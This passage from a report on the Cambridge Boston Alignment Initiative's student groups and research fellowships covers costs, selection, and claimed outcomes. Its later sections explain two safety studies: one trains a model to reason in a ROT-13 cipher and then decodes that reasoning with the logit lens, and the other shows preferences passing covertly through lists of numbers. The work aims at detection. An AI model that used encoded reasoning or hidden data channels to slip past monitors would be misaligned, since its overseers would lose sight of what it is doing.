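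The main weakness is that the inputs are mostly what the post calls "first-pass guesses", made by Center for AI Safety staff and people who run such programs, often after only a moment's thought. Plausible disagreements about which research matters could change the final impact estimate a thousandfold. The student group is also a composite, so the figure of 140 is not a measurement of HAIST or MAIA. The model counts only technical research, so it leaves out any benefit from the groups' policy work.

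The real groups may also cost more than the model assumes. Open Philanthropy's December 2023 grant for MAIA alone was $612,470. If that covered one year and produced the same 50 QARYs, the estimate would fall to about 82 QARYs per million dollars, though the grant may have covered a longer period or a larger program. A better estimate would need records of what participants did several years later and a comparison with similar students who never joined. Neither CBAI nor either group has published such data.

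## The research fellowships since 2025

In June 2025 CBAI began paying research fellows to do AI safety research full time for about two months. Each fellow carries out an original project under an outside mentor, unlike students at CBAI's bootcamps, who work through set exercises. CBAI has advertised three of these fellowships, for summer 2025, spring 2026 and summer 2026.

### From application to finished project

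Undergraduates, graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and recent graduates can apply. They must be at least 18 and already have permission to work in the United States, because CBAI does not sponsor visas. Matching with mentors starts before the application deadline. For spring 2026, CBAI published a profile of each mentor in advance, listing the projects on offer and the qualifications the mentor wanted.

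Ogar (2026), in *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship in AI Safety 2026 (Fully-funded)*, lists four steps in the selection for that summer:

1. The applicant fills in a general form.
2. CBAI interviews the applicant for 15 minutes.
3. Some mentors set a question or test task, and applicants for technical projects also go through a code screening.
4. The mentor interviews the applicant.

During the nine-week program, mentors give each fellow one or two hours a week, so much of the daily help has to come from the research manager. According to CBAI's job advertisement, managers meet fellows often, help them debug code and find relevant literature, and advise on methods and data analysis. They also work with mentors to define clear objectives. The mentor and fellow decide what to study, and a manager can become a co-author only if both agree.

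Managers are supposed to spend about 70 percent of their time on this work and the rest running the program, which includes designing reading groups, inviting speakers and writing a weekly brief on developments in the field. CBAI had one technical and one governance manager for spring 2026, or one for every seven or eight fellows if all 15 places were filled. It later advertised for another employee to improve how the program supports fellows (*Research Program Associate, AI Safety*).

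Fellows also attend weekly workshops and talks. They get free weekday lunches and dinners, and can use the office at any hour. The computing budget pays for access to commercial AI models and for rented graphics processors (GPUs), the chips researchers use to train and run models.

Fellows may produce a research paper, a blog post or a demonstration. CBAI offers to help them present the work at conferences, and says that members of the first cohort took their reports to policymakers in Washington. Fellows can apply for an extension. About half of the first cohort received funding for another one to four months, and the maximum extension rose to six months for summer 2026.

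### Subjects and university ties

The summer 2026 fellowship had four tracks:

- **Technical AI safety** included interpretability, the safety of systems in which several AIs interact, and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification).
- **AI governance** covered regulation, international coordination and the institutions that manage risks from powerful AI.
- **Technical governance** dealt with subjects that need both kinds of knowledge, such as testing models, setting standards and controlling access to computing power.
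- **Economics of transformative AI** covered growth, jobs and market concentration.

Ogar names five local research groups that fellows could expect to work with: Max Tegmark's lab, the Algorithmic Alignment Group and FutureTech at MIT; David Bau's lab at Northeastern; and the Science of Natural and Artificial Intelligence Group at Harvard. Some of the 2025 fellowships were joint positions with FutureTech or Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, and those fellows could use offices at MIT or Harvard. In spring 2026, CBAI expected fellows with mentors in the Cambridge area to spend at least one day a week in their mentor's lab.

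One fellow on the governance side, Catherine Simons, helped FutureTech review ways of reducing AI risks and how organizations respond to those risks. According to MIT's *Catherine Simons*, she was studying for a master's degree in computing, and had previously earned a first degree in Russian and Eurasian studies and researched free expression at PEN America. CBAI evidently accepts fellows without a long record in machine learning.

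Mentors also come from well outside Boston. The calls for 2026 mention Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and the research organization RAND, among others.

### The three cohorts

The terms below come from CBAI's 2025 call on the discussion site LessWrong, its spring 2026 call on the EA Forum and Ogar's copy of the summer 2026 call. The figure of 30 places comes from AI Safety Tracker's *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship 2026* (2026), an automated events listing. That figure fits CBAI's stated plan to double the cohort.

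| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Two months, from June | 2 February to 10 April | 8 June to 10 August |
| Length | About nine weeks | Ten weeks | Nine weeks |
| Places advertised | Up to 15 | Up to 15 | 30 |
| Fellows enrolled | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Stipend | $8,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| Housing | Provided, or up to $2,500 a month | Provided | Provided for fellows from outside Cambridge |
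| Computing per fellow | Provided, amount not stated | Up to $10,000 | Up to $10,000 |

The stipend rose from $800 a week in spring 2026 to about $1,110 a week that summer. If CBAI filled all 30 summer places and every fellow used the full computing budget, stipends and computing alone would have cost $600,000, more than half of CBAI's total spending in 2024. For comparison, the $350,000 grant for summer 2025 works out to about $23,000 for each of 15 places.

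Even with 30 places, this would be a fairly small program. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors for the summer cohort alone.

CBAI almost certainly ran no autumn cohort in 2025, because it called the summer fellowship its first and the spring 2026 fellowship its "second iteration". It planned an autumn cohort for 2026, but no public call for one is known, so it probably did not run. Some summer fellows may still have been working in Cambridge that autumn on extensions.

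### Biosecurity, offices and the plans for 2026

CBAI also planned a separate fellowship on AI and biosecurity, the protection of people from dangerous biological agents. AI systems might help someone make such an agent or help researchers defend against one. In *Program Lead, AIxBio*, CBAI sought a founding organizer to start in May 2026 at a salary of $110,000 to $130,000. The organizer would recruit mentors, design the selection process and manage the program's research managers. Likely subjects included tests of what AI models can do in biology and the governance of research with both helpful and harmful uses.

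The advertisement lists SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Coefficient Giving as partners. CBAI's *Research Manager, AIxBio (Part-time)* shows that it was also willing to hire part-time managers who would keep their other jobs, which may have been meant to attract working biologists. There is no public sign that the fellowship has admitted anyone. The plan was serious enough to include several paid jobs, but CBAI may have delayed or dropped it.

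The growth in offices is also hard to confirm. CBAI offered fellows one office near Harvard Square in 2025 and "offices" there in summer 2026. It has a site manager for Harvard Square, which suggests it has space elsewhere. It may have three offices in Cambridge if the total includes space for the student groups, though CBAI and the groups share some workspace.

CBAI planned to run three fellowship cycles in 2026, double the number of places and quadruple its staff. It publicly announced two of the cycles and doubled the number of places it advertised. Whether it filled those places or quadrupled its staff is unknown.

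### The results CBAI reports

CBAI cites much the same successes from its first cohort in each call and job advertisement. In the spring 2026 call, it wrote that fellows had "been accepted into NeurIPS and ICLR", two leading machine learning conferences, and had joined Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Constellation, an AI safety research center in Berkeley. In later advertisements, CBAI specified that the NeurIPS paper was a spotlight at an interpretability workshop. Workshops usually review papers less strictly than the main conference, although a spotlight means the organizers singled the paper out. CBAI also replaced Constellation with Redwood Research in the later lists. It does not name the fellows, so these could be two people or one person who moved.

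CBAI does not give the titles of the ICLR papers either, or say how many there were. Without titles, outsiders cannot check whether the papers came from fellowship projects or whether they appeared in the main conference.

### Reading a model's coded reasoning

Ching Fang worked on the workshop paper as a CBAI fellow, according to a footnote in the paper. Fang's co-author, Samuel Marks of Anthropic, was presumably the mentor and appears to be the Sam Marks who sat on CBAI's board in 2024.

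Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can check it for mistakes or harmful plans. This safeguard would be much weaker if models began to reason in a code. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) asked whether a researcher could recover such reasoning from a model's internal activity without knowing the code.

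They first had to make a model that reasoned in a simple cipher. They chose ROT-13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "Paris" becomes "Cnevf". The open models they tried could not reason in ROT-13 on request, so they collected responses from a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 70 billion parameters, converted the reasoning into ROT-13 and left the final answers in English. They then trained the same model on about 85,500 of these examples, which took around 25 hours on five GPUs.

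To test it, they put together 50 questions, each about the capital of a famous person's home state or of the state where the person died. One was about the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, so the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California before it could answer. Its coded reasoning included the right person 73.5 percent of the time and the right state 83.7 percent, so the model could still reason usefully in the cipher.

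Fang and Marks then applied a technique called the logit lens. A language model processes text through a series of layers and normally chooses the next word using only the output of the last one. The logit lens applies that final step to an earlier layer to show which word ranks highest there. In the middle-to-late layers, this tended to be the plain English version of the coded word the model was about to complete. The match was best around layer 58.

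They reconstructed whole passages from these words by removing repeats and having a small language model turn the rest into readable English. A larger model then compared the passages with the true reasoning. Layer 58 gave much better results than layer 40. Averaging several nearby layers hardly helped, but keeping only high-scoring words improved the results significantly.

This result is promising, but the case was an easy one. Fang and Marks point out that they trained the model on translations of its own English reasoning, which may have left its internal activity mostly in English. A code that developed on its own during reinforcement learning might be more complex and correspond less neatly to English. They also identified layer 58 as the best layer by checking against the true translation, so someone who did not know the code would need another way to choose one.

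### How a preference for owls can hide in numbers

A second project involved Zhuofan Ying, who listed both Columbia University and CBAI as affiliations and was probably a fellow. Ying worked with David Bau's lab at Northeastern and with researchers elsewhere. It is unclear whether this work led to one of the ICLR papers.

In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus, Orgad and colleagues (2025) tried to explain subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's preferences from data that seems meaningless. For example, if a model that likes owls generates lists of numbers, a second model trained on those lists may come to like owls too.

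Their explanation depends on how a model represents tokens, the words and pieces of text it handles as units. A model has tens of thousands of tokens but only thousands of internal dimensions to represent them, so some unrelated tokens may overlap. Zur and colleagues called these tokens entangled. If "owl" overlaps with "087", a model with a preference for owls will produce "087" slightly more often, and training another model on "087" will make it more likely to produce "owl".

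They tested this on Qwen-2.5 7B Instruct, a small open model. When they told it to love the number 23, the probability that it named the cat as its favorite animal rose from 1 percent to 90 percent. Such prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, while the original method of training on numbers had worked for 7. Numbers entangled with an animal were also more common in the training data for that animal. But when the researchers filtered out low-probability tokens, subliminal learning still succeeded about 28 percent of the time, down from 60 percent, so entanglement through rare tokens explained at most part of the effect.

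Readers on LessWrong raised other doubts. One noted that the team had not directly measured the overlap between "owl" and "087". Another recalled that in the original research, changing the order of the numbers had greatly weakened the effect, which would be odd if individual numbers caused most of it.

*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) later settled part of this dispute. Using a different training setup, researchers directly changed the overlap between tokens. When they removed a token's overlap, the hidden preference stopped leaking through that token. They also found that entanglement was a cause of the effect in the original number experiments but not the main one, which made it less important than Ying and the others' post had suggested.

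### What a list of successes leaves out

These two projects show that people connected with the fellowship have done serious research in a short time, but they are weak evidence about the typical fellow. CBAI has not published a full list of the first cohort or what each member did next. Its list of successes may also cover fewer people than it seems to. Fang, for instance, accounts for both the spotlight paper and a job at Goodfire.

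About half of the fellows received extensions. This is the only figure that covers the whole cohort, and it suggests that CBAI thought many projects were worth continuing. But that was CBAI's own judgment, and some strong fellows may have left for jobs or returned to their degrees without asking for more money.

It is also hard to know how much the fellowship changed anyone's career. Fang already had a doctorate from Columbia, a research post at Harvard and a paper chosen for a talk at ICLR in 2024, and might well have found a similar job without CBAI. Still, Fang began a fellowship at Goodfire only three months after starting at CBAI and became a full-time employee in November 2025. A new interpretability paper written with a researcher at Anthropic probably helped. At Goodfire, Fang works mainly on using interpretability for scientific discovery, so a job at a company close to the field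 does not always mean a career in AI safety.

A better test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. CBAI could use its interview and test results to find people of similar ability, then record how many in each group were doing safety research two or three years later. Rejected applicants may join MATS or another program, so the comparison would measure what CBAI adds beyond their alternatives. It would also need several cohorts, because with 15 people in each group, a difference of eight successes to five could easily be due to chance.
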